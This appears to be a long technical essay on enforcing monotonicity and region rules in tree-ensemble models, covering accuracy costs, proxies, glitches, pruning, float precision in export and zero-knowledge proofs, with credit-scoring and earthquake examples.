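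Some of the Polish rules may be wrong. One requires that predicted risk never fall as the ratio of long-term liabilities to equity rises. This makes sense while equity is positive. But a company that owes more than it owns has negative equity, so its ratio is below zero, and the model can't treat it as riskier on this feature than a company with no long-term debt. The rule is therefore wrong for the companies closest to failure, though other ratios can still raise their scores. Koklev doesn't discuss this case.

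### Rules that point the wrong way

Reversing every direction increased XGBoost's average drop in AUC from 0.9% to 8.6%, with a range from 2.5% to 21.2%. Koklev takes this as evidence that the original directions were right. The result supports the directions as a set, but one wrong direction among nine or 41 could easily go unnoticed, because reversing the others would still make the model much worse.

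Koklev's rules for the Taiwan data don't allow a higher credit limit to lower the predicted risk. Yet *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) found that in the same data, the share of customers who default falls as the limit rises. This is probably because banks give high limits to customers they already trust. The trend doesn't prove the rule wrong, because the rule compares customers who are alike in every other feature and the trend does not. But it is a reason to train the model again without that rule.

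Even the rule that a longer payment delay must not lower the predicted risk is not always supported by data. *Monotonic Neural Additive Models* (2022) found that the default rate in the Taiwan data did not rise steadily with the delay. The paper suggests two reasons, both of which involve someone acting on the risk before the outcome is known: lenders sell late debts to collection agencies, which press hard for payment, and people with a record of default rarely get credit, so they drop out of the data.

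A lender can test whether its constraints point in the right direction by removing or reversing them one at a time and comparing the model's accuracy on held-out data. If the model is more accurate with a constraint reversed, either the original direction is wrong or something missing from the data hides the relationship.

### An earthquake model that lost 13 points

Kumar's March 2026 study of the Christchurch earthquake sites found a far higher cost. Of the 7,291 sites, 42% spread sideways. In the four rules, $g$ is the groundwater depth, $\ell$ the distance to the nearest open edge, $s$ the slope, $p$ the strength of the shaking and $f$ the log-odds of spreading:

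| Rule | Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Deep groundwater | $g > 5$ m | $f \le 0$ |
| Shaking | $p_1 \le p_2$, with all other features equal | $f_1 \le f_2$ |
| Distance | $\ell > 2.5$ km and $p < 0.35$ g | $f \le 0$ |
| Flat ground | $s < 0.1$%, $\ell > 2.5$ km and $p < 0.35$ g | $f \le 0$ |

All but the shaking rule are region rules, and any model that obeys the distance rule also obeys the flat-ground rule.

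Kumar trained two kinds of model on 5,832 sites and tested them on 1,459. One was XGBoost. The other was the explainable boosting machine, called the additive model below because it adds up a curve for each feature and a table for each pair. These are the models on which Kumar checked all four rules:

| Model | Monotone features | Test accuracy | Rules obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | none | 82.5% | none |
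| XGBoost | groundwater, distance, shaking | 69.3% | shaking |
| Additive | none | 80.1% | none |
| Additive | shaking | 70.5% | shaking |
| Additive | all four | 67.2% | shaking, distance, flat ground |

The constraints lowered XGBoost's accuracy by 13.2 percentage points, or about 193 more wrong predictions on the test sites, and guaranteed only one of the four rules. Ten-fold cross-validation also showed a drop, from 83.2% to 67.4%, so the loss was not due to one particular split. A model that always predicts no spreading would be right at 58% of sites and would obey all four rules. The constraints reduced XGBoost's lead over that model from about 24 points to 11.

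The additive model with four constraints came closest to full compliance. It broke only the deep-groundwater rule.

Kumar then compared 33 variants that differed in tree depth, number of trees and number of pair tables. The comparison checked only the shaking rule, on 120 sampled profiles in which shaking rises while the other features stay fixed. The free variants were 74.0% to 84.2% accurate, but they broke the rule in nearly every profile. The constrained variants had no violations in the sample, but were 67.2% to 70.5% accurate.

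### What a cap would have secured

Kumar concludes that enforcing physical consistency measurably reduces accuracy, and that even the most constrained model could not satisfy all the rules. But none of the 33 variants capped the score in the forbidden regions, which Kumar mentions only as a promising extension. The following calculation is not from the study.

One can replace the score $f$ with $\min(f, 0)$ wherever groundwater is deeper than 5 m, and wherever the distance exceeds 2.5 km and shaking is below 0.35 g. The model then predicts no spreading in either region, so it obeys the deep-groundwater, distance and flat-ground rules regardless of what its trees contain.

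The cap also doesn't break the shaking rule in a model that already obeys it, because weaker shaking never takes a site out of either region.

| Model with the cap | Expected accuracy | Rules obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, free | close to 82.5% | all except shaking |
| XGBoost, three monotone features | close to 69.3% | all four |
| Additive, shaking monotone | close to 70.5% | all four |

The accuracies are estimates from the formula $q(b-a)$. The forced answer is right for all four training sites in the distance region. The deep-groundwater rule covers depths from 5 m to the dataset's maximum of 6.05 m, a range that probably includes few sites. The cap would bring free XGBoost below 80% only if it removed a net 37 correct predictions on the test set.

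Three of the four rules could therefore have been satisfied with almost no loss of accuracy. The capped free model would obey as many rules as the most constrained model in the study and be about 15 points more accurate. The shaking rule still reduces accuracy substantially. In the additive models, too, constraining shaking alone lowered accuracy by 9.6 points, and constraining the other three features as well lowered it by only 3.3 more.

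### Why the two studies differ so much

The two studies use different measures, so a 13-point loss of accuracy can't be compared directly with a 2.9% loss of AUC. A related study reports both measures, which allows a rough comparison. In *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*, Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026) used the same sites, with elevation as a fifth feature. They trained an unconstrained additive model, then redrew its curves for groundwater, shaking and distance by hand to match the physics. They also replaced the parts of the related pair tables that differed most from the physics. Accuracy fell from 80% to 75%, and AUC from 0.88 to 0.80. That 9% loss of AUC is about three times the largest loss in Koklev's benchmark.

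Sample size doesn't explain the gap, because Kumar's training set was nearly as large as the Polish one and eight times the size of the German one. The software doesn't explain it either. Both studies used XGBoost, and Kumar's constrained models stayed between 68% and 70% at all 12 settings of depth and number of trees.

The best-supported explanation is that the shaking rule contradicts the data. Kumar took the rule's direction from physics, whereas Koklev checked directions against the training data and left ambiguous features unconstrained. In the unconstrained additive model of Hsiao and colleagues, the curve for shaking lowers the predicted risk below 0.42 g, raises it between 0.42 and 0.51 g, and lowers it sharply above 0.51 g. Their training data include 35 sites with shaking above 0.51 g and groundwater shallower than 1.2 m, where spreading should be likely, but only two of them spread.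 The physically correct direction is therefore partly reversed relative to the data, and the loss is in line with the loss from Koklev's reversed rules.

Why the data look like this is less certain. Hsiao and colleagues suspect a missing factor such as soil type. An invented example shows how that could work. Suppose that stronger shaking raises the risk by 10 points on both loose and firm soil, but most of the strongly shaken sites happen to be firm:

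| Shaking | Share of sites on loose soil | Risk on loose soil | Risk on firm soil | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 g | 80% | 70% | 10% | 58% |
| 0.55 g | 20% | 80% | 20% | 32% |

In a model without soil type as an input, the predicted risk falls from 58% to 32%. The physical law applies when everything else is equal, including the soil, but the formal rule holds only the recorded features equal, so a model can break it and still predict well. One site in the study by Hsiao and colleagues fits this account. It lay 90 metres from the river, shook at 0.52 g and did not spread. The free model predicted this correctly because its table for distance and shaking subtracted 3.7 from the score. The edited table added 3.2, and the prediction became wrong.

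The free model's test accuracy may also depend partly on location. All the sites come from one earthquake, so the strength of shaking at a site partly indicates where in the city it is. A free model could use narrow ranges of shaking strength to pick out neighbourhoods where the ground spread. If neighbouring sites are in both the training and test sets, this would raise its test accuracy without helping in the next earthquake. Nobody has tested this, but holding out whole districts would be a simple way to do so.

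A rule that conflicts with the data doesn't always reduce accuracy. Abbas, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk*, predicted whether bladder cancer would return in 435 trial patients. Contrary to medical expectation, recurrence fell from 45% at the earliest tumour stage to 28% at the next, probably because doctors treated the more advanced cancers more aggressively. An unconstrained XGBoost model learned this pattern. When the researchers raised only a patient's tumour stage, by one level, the predicted risk fell in 74% of cases. Constraints on seven of the 18 features removed every such reversal, and the average AUC was 0.723 with them and 0.718 without.

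The results seem to differ from those of the earthquake models because the tumour models could use more features besides the constrained ones. Tumour stage was not among the ten most important features even in the unconstrained model, and 11 features had no constraint. The earthquake models had only four features, and shaking was a strong one. However, the trial had too few patients to detect a small loss in accuracy.

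Abbas and colleagues also found that the constrained model hardly used tumour stage any more, which had a median importance rank of 17th out of 18. A monotonicity rule forbids the wrong direction, but a model can satisfy it by ignoring the feature. For example, a lender's model can obey the income rule without using income. When the data show the opposite trend, ignoring the feature is often the best fit the rule allows. Abbas and colleagues consider this safer than an inverted effect, since another hospital may assign treatment differently, but it will still disappoint a doctor who expects the model to weigh tumour stage.

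Calibration did not reveal the reversals in the free model. After a standard correction, its calibration slope was 1.00, the ideal value, but the reversals remained. This is expected when the data themselves contradict medical knowledge, because calibration compares predictions only with the data.

### When a rule raises accuracy

The best constrained model can't be more accurate on the training data than the best unconstrained one, because every constrained model is also available to the unconstrained learner. The constrained model can be more accurate on new data if the rule is true and the unconstrained learner has fitted noise.

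Suppose that in the wider population 60% of applicants in a lower income band repay their loans, and 70% in a higher one. The lender has a small sample with equally many people from each band, and in it the rates happen to be 72% and 58%. A free model learns those rates. A monotone model may not let the rate fall, so the closest it can come is 65% for both:

| | Lower band | Higher band | Sum of squared errors |
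|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 60% | 70% | – |
| Free model | 72% | 58% | 0.0288 |
| Monotone model | 65% | 65% | 0.0050 |

The rule cuts the error by more than four fifths without any extra data. Such an adjustment never increases the error when the true rates obey the rule, because the pairs of rates that obey it form a convex set, and moving an estimate to the nearest point of a convex set never takes it further from any point inside the set. If the true rates were instead 70% and 60%, they would break the rule, and applying it would raise the error from the free model's 0.0008 to 0.0050.

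The benefit should therefore be largest where data are scarce or noisy, as *A Unified Framework of Constrained Regression* (2014) also suggests. The solubility model of Ramani and colleagues gives some evidence for this. They trained it with five random seeds, with and without its temperature rules. The rules mainly made the model steadier, cutting the variance of its predictions between seeds by 44% to 72%. The gain in accuracy was small. The model's overall error is around 0.7, and the rules lowered the typical error by 0.0205 for substances on which the training sources disagreed and by only 0.0018 for the rest.

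The bladder-cancer model contained noise that a true rule would remove. Patients with more tumours had more recurrences in the trial, yet in 20% of the researchers' checks the unconstrained model predicted a lower risk when a tumour was added. The credit data give little evidence that rules improve accuracy. On German Credit, the constrained CatBoost model had a slightly higher AUC than the unconstrained one, but the confidence interval for the difference ran from a loss of 0.8% to a gain of 1.9%.

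### How to run a fair comparison

The lender can measure how much accuracy it loses by imposing its income rule in much the same way as Koklev did. The models with and without the rule need the same features, training cases and test cases. If the lender will use the model on future applicants, the test cases should come from a later period than the training cases. For the Lending Club data, Koklev trained on loans from 2007 to 2015 and tested on loans from 2017 and 2018.

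The unconstrained and constrained models each need their own tuning, from the same list of settings. On Give Me Some Credit, the best unconstrained XGBoost model had 2,000 trees of depth 3, and the best constrained one had 500 trees of depth 9. If the lender reuses the unconstrained model's settings for the constrained one, it will blame the rule for accuracy lost to a poor choice of depth. Abbas and colleagues tuned once and used the same settings for both, which isolates the effect of the constraints but may favour one of the models.

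Auguste and colleagues showed for LightGBM that the method of enforcing a rule reduces accuracy beyond what the rule itself does. A lender that loses a lot of accuracy with the basic method should try the other two before giving up the rule.

Comparing the models case by case then makes small differences visible. Suppose both are right about 85% of the time on 10,000 test applicants and disagree on 300. The free model is right on 170 of these and the constrained one on 130, so the rule costs 40 decisions, or 0.4 points. If the lender treats the two accuracies as independent, the 95% margin on the difference is about 1 point, and the cost could be zero. But the models share most of their errors, and only the 300 disagreements matter. The standard error of the difference is roughly

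$$\frac{\sqrt{300}}{10{,}000} \approx 0.17 \text{ points},$$

which gives a margin of 0.34 and an interval from 0.06 to 0.74 points.

AUC has no such simple count, so Koklev used a paired bootstrap. The bootstrap draws a new test set of the same size from the original, with replacement, and calculates the loss in AUC using both models on that draw. It repeats this 1,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

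These intervals reflect only the choice of test cases. A different training sample or random seed could also change the loss of accuracy, and Koklev names the single split per dataset as a limitation. The lender should repeat the whole comparison on several splits and look at how much the loss varies. The splits' training sets overlap, so a significance test that treats them as independent will understate the uncertainty.

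If the constraints reduce accuracy a lot, the lender can remove them one at a time to find which is responsible, then look at the cases where the constrained and unconstrained models disagree. The unconstrained model may be right about those cases because of something the files don't record, as may be true of soil type at the earthquake sites. If so, collecting that feature may reduce the accuracy lost to the rule.

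## Where the guarantee stops once the model is in use

Suppose the lender has accepted the loss of accuracy and has a proof that its model obeys both rules. The proof covers a function of three numbers, but whether the lender treats applicants as intended also depends on what those numbers stand for, who applies, and what the software does before and after running the trees.

### When other features change too

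A customer who hears that a higher income never lowers the score may wrongly conclude that a better-paid job can't lower it. The income rule holds every other feature fixed, but a new job can change other features too.

Suppose the lender adds a fourth feature, years in the current job. An applicant leaves a job of six years for one that pays 10,000 more. The higher income adds 0.3 to the score and losing six years in the job subtracts 0.5, so the score falls by 0.2 even though the model still obeys the income rule. The lender can find such cases by rescoring returning customers and looking for scores that fell after an apparent improvement.

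To rule them out, the lender has to write the combined change as a two-input rule of its own. For any $x$ and $x'$ with the same age and debt ratio,

$$\text{income}(x') \ge \text{income}(x) + 10{,}000 \;\land\; \text{years}(x') = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{score}(x') \ge \text{score}(x).$$

A solver can check this on the finished model, but constraining each feature's direction separately cannot enforce it. The lender may also decide that the lower score is right, since new employees might lose their jobs more often. In that case the lender should change what it tells customers.

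### Proxies for a protected attribute

The lender might also require that two adults who differ only in age get the same score. Leaving age out of the trees and declining minors with a guard satisfies this rule. But Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, points out that credit history length can stand in for age. If histories start at 18, a model that declines everyone with less than eight years of history declines every applicant under 26. It still obeys the rule, which compares a 25-year-old only with older people whose histories are equally short.

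A feature that reveals a protected attribute in this way is called a proxy. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank whose training data omit skin colour but include postcodes. Several features together can also reveal an attribute. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives the example of a person's browsing history, which can reveal gender.

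A lender can't tell from the trees alone whether a model uses a proxy; it also needs facts about its applicants. In a credit example from *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025), no female applicant is both single and borrowing for a car, so any single applicant borrowing for a car is a man. One model could approve single applicants who want a car, and another could approve single men who want a car. The two models make the same decision for every applicant who can exist, but only the second tests gender. The paper also proves that wherever a proxy exists, one can construct two equivalent decision processes, one of which counts as biased.

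Sharma's test looks for a range of a feature's values in which one group is concentrated. Let $\pi$ be the group's share of all applicants, and let $B$ be the strength of evidence that the lender is willing to tolerate. The test flags the feature if the group's share in some range reaches

$$T = \frac{B\pi}{1-\pi+B\pi}.$$

Suppose 10% of applicants are over 65 and the lender sets $B = 19$, which gives a threshold of 68%. If 75% of the applicants with the longest credit histories are over 65, the test flags the feature. A correlation over all applicants could miss this, because it averages that range with the rest. The threshold depends on $\pi$ so that small groups get the same protection as large ones. A fixed threshold of 95% would require evidence of strength 19 for a group that makes up half the applicants, but 614 for a group that makes up 3%. Very narrow ranges produce false alarms,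 since everyone in a range with one applicant belongs to the same group.

The test examines one feature at a time, so it misses combinations. The lender can look for those by training a second model to predict the protected attribute from all the features together.

Fairness measures on the outputs may not reveal proxies either. The credit models in *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* (2026) looked fair by the usual regulatory standards, yet marital status influenced their predictions more than any other demographic feature. That is a reason to investigate, but influence alone doesn't show that marital status was a proxy for gender.

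Removing a proxy also removes any legitimate information it carries about repayment. Sharma instead adjusts the proxy by adding a correction, calculated from the applicant's other features, so that it reveals less about the applicant's group. On synthetic and public data, models with the corrected proxy predicted better than models without the proxy.

The correction can undo a monotonicity guarantee, a problem Sharma does not discuss. If the correction depends on income, a raise also changes the corrected credit history. The applicant's score can then fall, even if the trees are monotone in income when that history is held fixed. The lender has to verify the correction and the trees together, or calculate the correction only from features that have no monotonicity rule.

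### Behaviour that no rule covers

The lender's two rules do not constrain most of the model's behaviour. For example, they allow it to score an applicant 0.4 at age 34, −0.3 at 35 and 0.5 at 36, with income and debt ratio unchanged. The model would then decline the applicant at 35 but not at 34 or 36.

Chandra and colleagues define such a glitch by three inputs $x^- < x < x^+$ that differ in one feature, where the middle score lies below both others or above both. Its magnitude is the smaller of the two jumps divided by the distance between the outer inputs:

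$$\frac{\min\big(\lvert f(x)-f(x^-)\rvert,\ \lvert f(x)-f(x^+)\rvert\big)}{x^+ - x^-}.$$

Here the jumps are 0.7 and 0.8 over two years, so the magnitude is 0.35 per year. The lender's monotonicity constraints rule out glitches in income and debt ratio, but not in age.

Chandra and colleagues searched 15 models and found at least one feature with a glitch in every model. In three of them, every feature had one. The threshold for counting a glitch was low, at a magnitude of 0.001 with features rescaled to run from 0 to 1, but the steepest glitch measured 2.66.

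Many abrupt changes are harmless, since any classifier has to switch from one class to the other somewhere. The researchers also listed test points where a small change of input could flip the predicted class. In six of ten models, more than 85% of these points lay near training examples of both classes, where one would expect a boundary. Glitches were much rarer, so searching for them gives a reviewer a shorter list to check.

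Deciding whether an ensemble has a glitch above a given magnitude is NP-complete even for trees of depth 4, but checking one applicant is easy. The score is constant between neighbouring age thresholds, so one prediction per interval reveals every glitch in age for that person. The lender should then count the training cases in any interval with a glitch, because Chandra and colleagues suspect that most glitches come from a lack of data, though they have not tested this. A constraint on age would remove the glitch but could be wrong, because risk may really fall until middle age and then rise.

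### Inputs outside the proof

A proof over stated ranges doesn't cover inputs outside them, even real ones. Kumar rounded the ranges of the earthquake data to convenient limits, which left out two of the 7,291 sites. One had a slope of 10.9%, above the limit of 10.5%, and the other had slightly weaker shaking than the minimum. The lender might prove its rules for incomes up to 500,000 and then receive an application with an income of 6,000,000, entered in another currency.

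If the trees' leaves hold constants, the lender can often extend the proof to applicants outside the ranges it covers. Once a feature is past its outermost threshold, moving it further doesn't change the result of any test. So if the ranges in the proof extend past the outermost thresholds on both sides, an applicant outside them reaches the same leaves as they would if their values were moved back into range. A region rule then holds for that applicant too, provided that the move keeps them in the rule's region. This argument fails for leaves that contain a linear formula.

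Ranges can also be too wide and include impossible inputs. In *PINE*, Yajima and Matsui (2026) compared ensembles before and after removing trees and found that some differences occurred only at such inputs. In a dataset of criminal defendants, one of these inputs had both no prior offences and more than three. The lender can exclude such combinations from a proof by adding a formula that forbids them. The program that receives applications must then reject them too, because a coding error could create one. A log of rejected and out-of-range applications shows how often real inputs fall outside the proof.

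### Guarantees that depend on past data

A lender may want to prune its model, which means removing trees after training to save time and memory. Yajima and Matsui's method, PINE, guarantees that the pruned model will usually give the same answer as the original. It first fits a measure of how unusual an input is. It then sorts $n$ further examples by this measure and sets the limit at the $k$-th smallest value, with

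$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil.$$

With 999 examples and $\alpha = 0.05$, the limit is the 950th smallest value. A new applicant has at least a 95% chance of falling within the limit if the applicant and the examples are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A solver finds a smaller set of trees, with new weights, that agrees with the original on every input within the limit. If the solver runs out of time without finding a difference, this agreement has not been proved.

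On 12 datasets, PINE removed an average of 45% of the trees at $\alpha = 0.05$ and 68% at $\alpha = 0.8$. The pruned models agreed with the originals on more than 99% of test cases. Methods that pruned only for accuracy kept similar accuracy but could change many more individual predictions.

In a recession, applicants may have combinations of income and debt that the examples rarely contained. The lender can watch for this by counting how many applicants fall beyond the limit. If it expects about 5% and finds 12% in a large sample, the 95% guarantee no longer applies.

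Even in stable times, PINE's guarantee doesn't protect the rule about minors. The lender's files contain few minors or none, so minors will probably fall beyond the limit, where the pruned model may approve them. Whether pruning preserves the rule depends on how the trees enforce it. As long as the new weights are non-negative, a two-class forest in which every tree declines minors still declines them, and an ensemble of monotone trees stays monotone. But if a boosted ensemble relies on a value of −10 in the forced leaf of its first tree, pruning that tree removes the protection.

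A guard in front of the model is unaffected. Another option is FIPE, an earlier method that preserves the predicted class on every input. It therefore keeps region rules intact, but it can remove fewer trees.

### From the verified trees to the running program

Small numerical differences matter more for trees than for smooth models. Rounding an input to a continuous function usually changes the output only slightly, as ONNX's *Issues when switching to float* explains, but a tree may take the other branch. (ONNX is a file format for moving models between programs.)

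A 32-bit number has about seven significant digits, so 5.00000001 rounds to 5.0. If the earthquake model has a forced leaf for groundwater deeper than 5 m, a site at 5.00000001 m reaches that leaf in 64-bit arithmetic but not in 32-bit. If the lender stores age as a decimal, an age of 17.9999999, about three seconds short of 18, rounds to 18.0 and the applicant passes as an adult. Three seconds hardly matter, but the rule as written no longer holds, and the score can jump as much as for any other change of leaf. Storing age in whole years avoids the problem.

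Thresholds can also move when the lender exports the model. According to *Tricky detail when converting a random forest from scikit-learn into ONNX*, scikit-learn converts the input to 32 bits before comparing it with the threshold, while ONNX compares two numbers of the same type. For example, if the test is $x \le 5.0000003$, the nearest 32-bit number to the threshold is about 5.00000048. An input equal to that number fails the original test but passes the exported one. Rounding the threshold down instead of to the nearest 32-bit number prevents this for 32-bit inputs, because none of them lies between the old threshold and the new one.

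Data preparation steps can cause the same problem. ONNX's *Discrepencies with StandardScaler* describes an exported scaling step that multiplies by $1/y$ where the original divides by $y$. The results can differ in the last digit, which is enough to send an input down a different path in a tree. The 2022 notebook *Lightgbm, double, discrepencies* traced disagreements between LightGBM and ONNX to precision, because LightGBM's thresholds have 64 bits and ONNX trees at the time used 32. Random test applicants will rarely expose such differences, so the lender should test values at and next to every threshold or, better still, verify the exported file itself.

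Kumar's formulas cover only complete records, because they give every node two outcomes, below the threshold or not. A guard that declines applicants with age < 18 also misses blank ages, since comparing a missing number with 18 gives "false" in most programming languages. Blank fields therefore need a separate check, and the lender should decline or return applications without an age before they reach the model.

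Category codes can change while the trees stay the same. Suppose the lender has a rule against gambling loans and numbers loan purposes alphabetically, with car as 0, gambling as 1 and home as 2. If someone adds "education" to the list, education becomes 1 and gambling becomes 2. The forced leaf now declines education loans and no longer stops gambling loans.

Retraining carries a similar risk if the column order changes. The setting (0, 1, −1) applies to age, income and debt ratio in that order. If a new data file swaps the last two columns, training runs normally but produces a model whose score cannot fall as debt rises. XGBoost's *Introduction to Model IO* distinguishes the trees from the settings used to build them, so the lender should keep its own record of which constraint applies to each column.

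Comparing the original and the running model on the same applicants often points to the cause of a discrepancy:

| Difference in scores | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| the same amount for everyone | the export left out the base score |
| large, for a few applicants close to a threshold | rounding of inputs or thresholds |
| only for applicants with blank fields | a different branch for missing values |
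| only for some categories | changed category codes |
| tiny, for almost everyone | rounding of leaf values or sums, which matters only near the decision threshold |

### What an outsider can check

A regulator can't tell from the lender's model file which training procedure produced the trees. XGBoost's *a compatibility note for saveRDS save* states that a model object in the R version may keep training settings outside its core components, but these stored settings don't prove that anyone used them to train the model. The regulator doesn't need this history to check the rule, because a solver can check the trees directly. With access only to the lender's application form, the regulator can show that the model breaks the rule by finding one minor it approves, but can't prove that the model always obeys the rule.

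If the lender refuses to reveal either its model or its data, it can offer a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic procedure that convinces another party that a statement is true without revealing the secrets behind it. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, February 2026) presented the first such proof for XGBoost training. The lender first publishes commitments, codes that fix the data and the model without disclosing them. It then proves that running the training procedure on the committed data gives exactly the committed model.

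Repeating the training inside the proof would be expensive, so the procedure checks the finished trees:

1. It recalculates the base score from the training labels.
2. It follows every training example through every tree and updates the example's score after each one.
3. It adds up the gradients from the leaves to the root of each tree. From these sums it checks that every split has the largest possible gain and that every leaf has the right value.

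The proof system does arithmetic modulo a large prime. A dishonest lender could exploit this by making a number wrap around so that a poor split looked best, so the protocol includes range checks to prevent it. For 100 trees of depth 5 on a credit-default dataset, the proof took 22 minutes on a fast local network and 38 minutes on a slower connection. The two parties exchanged 61 GB of data.

A valid proof doesn't show that the model obeys any of the lender's rules. The training procedure contains no region or monotonicity rule, so a model that approves minors can pass. A model with forced age tests would usually fail, because the age test is rarely the split with the largest gain. The paper doesn't discuss this consequence. The lender could certify an ordinary ensemble and put a guard in front of it, but the proof wouldn't cover the guard.

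A proof about the committed trees themselves would be more useful. It would be enough to show that every tree starts with the age test and that the base score and the forced leaves sum to at most zero. Melissaris and colleagues don't build such a proof, but they describe a related one for single decision trees. Confidential-PROFITT, from 2023, proves that training limited how much the splits reveal about a sensitive attribute.

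The commitment fixes the data but doesn't show that the applications are genuine, which would take additional proofs. The training proof also doesn't show that the lender uses the committed model for real applicants. It covers only a special version of XGBoost, with fixed-point arithmetic, equal-width bins and no specialised handling of missing values. That version stayed within one percentage point of ordinary XGBoost's accuracy, but a lender can't use the method to certify an ordinary XGBoost model it already has.

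ZKBoost handles only two classes, and the regulator has to take part while the proof runs. Sparrow, a 2024 system for ordinary trees and forests, produces proofs that anyone can check later, but it took about three to six times as long as ZKBoost's version for forests.

### What to record and what to recheck

For each model in use, the lender should keep:

- every rule as a formula, with its units, the ranges it covers and the treatment of blank fields
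- the exact model file, the base score, the number of trees used for prediction and the decision threshold
- the order of the columns, the category codes and every step that prepares the inputs
- the training data, the library versions and the constraint settings, listed by feature name
- any guard or cap, and every program that has to call it
- the result of each proof, with the solver's version, the number format and whether the solver finished
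- for guarantees based on samples, the dates of the sample and the permitted chance of error

Later changes affect different parts of the guarantee:

| Change | What to recheck |
|---|---|
| retraining or refitting | all rules on the new trees, and the column each constraint applies to |
| pruning, or predicting with fewer trees | region rules, and monotonicity unless every tree is monotone and all weights are non-negative |
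| export or a library update | scores at and next to every threshold, the base score and blank fields |
| a new category, unit or preparation step | the meaning of each rule in the new coding, then the rules on the whole path from form to decision |
| a new feature | proxies, and features that change together |
| a new decision threshold | region rules, other rules about decisions, and approval rates |
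| a change in who applies | approval rates, proxies, accuracy and guarantees based on past samples |
| a new legal requirement | conflicts with the existing rules, then the guard or the trees |
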